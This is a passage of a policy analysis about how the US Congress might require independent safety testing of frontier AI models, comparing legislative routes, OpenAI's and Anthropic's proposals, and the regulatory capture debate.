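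The number of sponsors is a minimum count of a bill's supporters, since many members vote for bills they did not sponsor. In September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Representative Lori Trahan's office, 2026) also announced a wider bipartisan appeal. But a member can want Congress to act on AI immediately and still oppose compulsory testing. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek she saw "bipartisan support for safety requirements", which she thought might include independent testing. Her caution about testing is consistent with the small number of sponsors.

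### Attaching testing to a bill Trump needs

Congress often gets a president to accept a provision he dislikes by putting it in a bill he can't easily refuse. The best candidate is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and has become law every year for more than six decades. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. This was the only one of his ten first-term vetoes that Congress overrode.

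That defense act also required NIST to develop what became its AI Risk Management Framework. So Congress has already made AI policy over Trump's veto, although he had not objected to the AI provisions and the framework is voluntary. A requirement to test Heron would be far more controversial. Opponents could argue that it was holding up soldiers' pay raises, and the leaders of the armed services committees usually drop anything that endangers the whole bill. In 2025 Republicans tried and failed to add limits on state AI laws to that year's defense act.

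A narrower provision would have a better chance. Congress could bar the Pentagon from buying any advanced model that CAISI or an approved outside evaluator had not tested. Tamarack could avoid the test only by giving up military customers, and if it took the test, its other customers would want to see the report. The rule would cover most large American developers, but not developers in Beijing or companies that sell only to the public.

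Waiting for the defense act would also delay the SAFE AI Act, because Congress usually finishes the defense act in December. If the SAFE AI Act became law that way at the end of December 2027, its main duties would begin at the end of June 2029, under the next president.

Bills that fund the government are better suited to paying for testing than to requiring it, because their policy conditions often expire with that year's funding. They could raise CAISI's $10 million budget without any new law on testing, and Trump would have to risk a government shutdown to block the increase.

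Budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some tax and spending bills with 51 votes, would be a poor way to require model testing. Senators can remove any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a testing requirement is mainly a regulation. A levy on AI companies might survive, but Trump could veto that too. Binder expects reconciliation to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool" for Democrats.

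Democrats can do two things without the president. The first is to get information, which committee chairs can subpoena. The White House accord has auditors report to each company's board, but a Senate committee could demand the reports and question the auditors under oath. It could also ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the results of their own tests. A subpoena can't force anyone to run a new test, and it can't keep a model's secrets safe once many senators have read about them. But Congress would have audits to study while it writes the law, and companies may fight a subpoena less hard than a permanent requirement.

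Democrats will also control confirmations. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider almost none of Trump's nominees. Democrats could offer to confirm some in return for his signature on a testing bill. But blocking nominees could hurt their own plans, because the head of Trahan's Office of AI Security would need Senate confirmation. If Trump signed the bill and the Senate still refused to confirm anyone he chose, the office would start without a permanent head.

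### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from a testing law

The leading developers say they favor regulation, and their proposals differ mostly in how easily the government could stop a model. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make CAISI central to federal oversight. That would suit OpenAI, which would face a single federal tester and has worked with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024. It would also give the public an evaluator that OpenAI could not hire or fire. The plan's weakness is CAISI's small budget.

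Anthropic prefers testing by private evaluators. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on October 16, and the reaction was so hostile that Anthropic promised within days to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would not let the department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

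Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that these auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. A lenient verifier could at least lose its license under the July FRONTIER Act, but it would risk little beyond its reputation under Anthropic's draft.

Anthropic's draft would also make it much harder to block a model than the July FRONTIER Act would. Suppose an evaluator finds that Heron could help someone start an epidemic. Both proposals would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent danger. FRONTIER would then let the Commerce Secretary suspend Heron provisionally and hold a hearing afterward, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to build its own case and persuade a federal judge first.

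The rules for the judge are a larger obstacle than delay, since judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. According to Hashim, the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. A judge would hear about the danger anyway, because the department would have to prove an imminent risk. But even after the department proved this, the judge would have to weigh the harm from the order, which could look very large for a model as useful as Heron.

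Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of the company's models. The draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". Court review is good protection against a president who wants to punish a company, but in an emergency it would be safer to let the government suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension.

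Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's own draft, which concerned a model's release and use. The wait would give evaluators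 more time than METR had with OpenAI's models in 2025.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Newsweek reports that he would consider one only if it were verifiable, "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely. The test of Anthropic's position will be whether its revised draft gives the government the powers he described in his essay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to control it. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, similarly wrote that technology executives draft the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek.

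A company can benefit from regulatory capture in two ways, which call for opposite remedies. It may want rules so expensive that smaller rivals can't comply, in which case Congress should exempt small companies or regulate less. Or it may want weak rules that cost it almost nothing and prevent stricter ones, in which case Congress should regulate more.

The fear of expensive rules is reasonable for a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, but much less so for the July FRONTIER Act, whose continuing assessments would apply to only about five companies. Amodei's proposed wait would also mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including his own.

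Companies did not create the demand for outside testing, either. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen want it, and Encode has attacked Anthropic's version as too weak, which would be odd if testing served only the incumbents.

That attack supports the fear of weak rules. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay evaluators who needed no license, and it would have barred states from adding their own requirements. Industry has also influenced the White House toward weaker rules. The White House shortened the review period in its June executive order after companies and Sacks objected.

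Campaign money partly supports Massie's argument, though it comes from more than one side. Leading the Future, a political group whose early donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose Alex Bores as its first target in 2025. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, which at first included an auditor requirement. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A member of Congress who votes for testing may therefore attract money from one AI company and opposition from people connected to another.

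Congress can best protect against regulatory capture by limiting what the companies decide for themselves. It can listen to Amodei on how long a useful test takes, since few people know more about it, and still have someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluator and set the pass mark.
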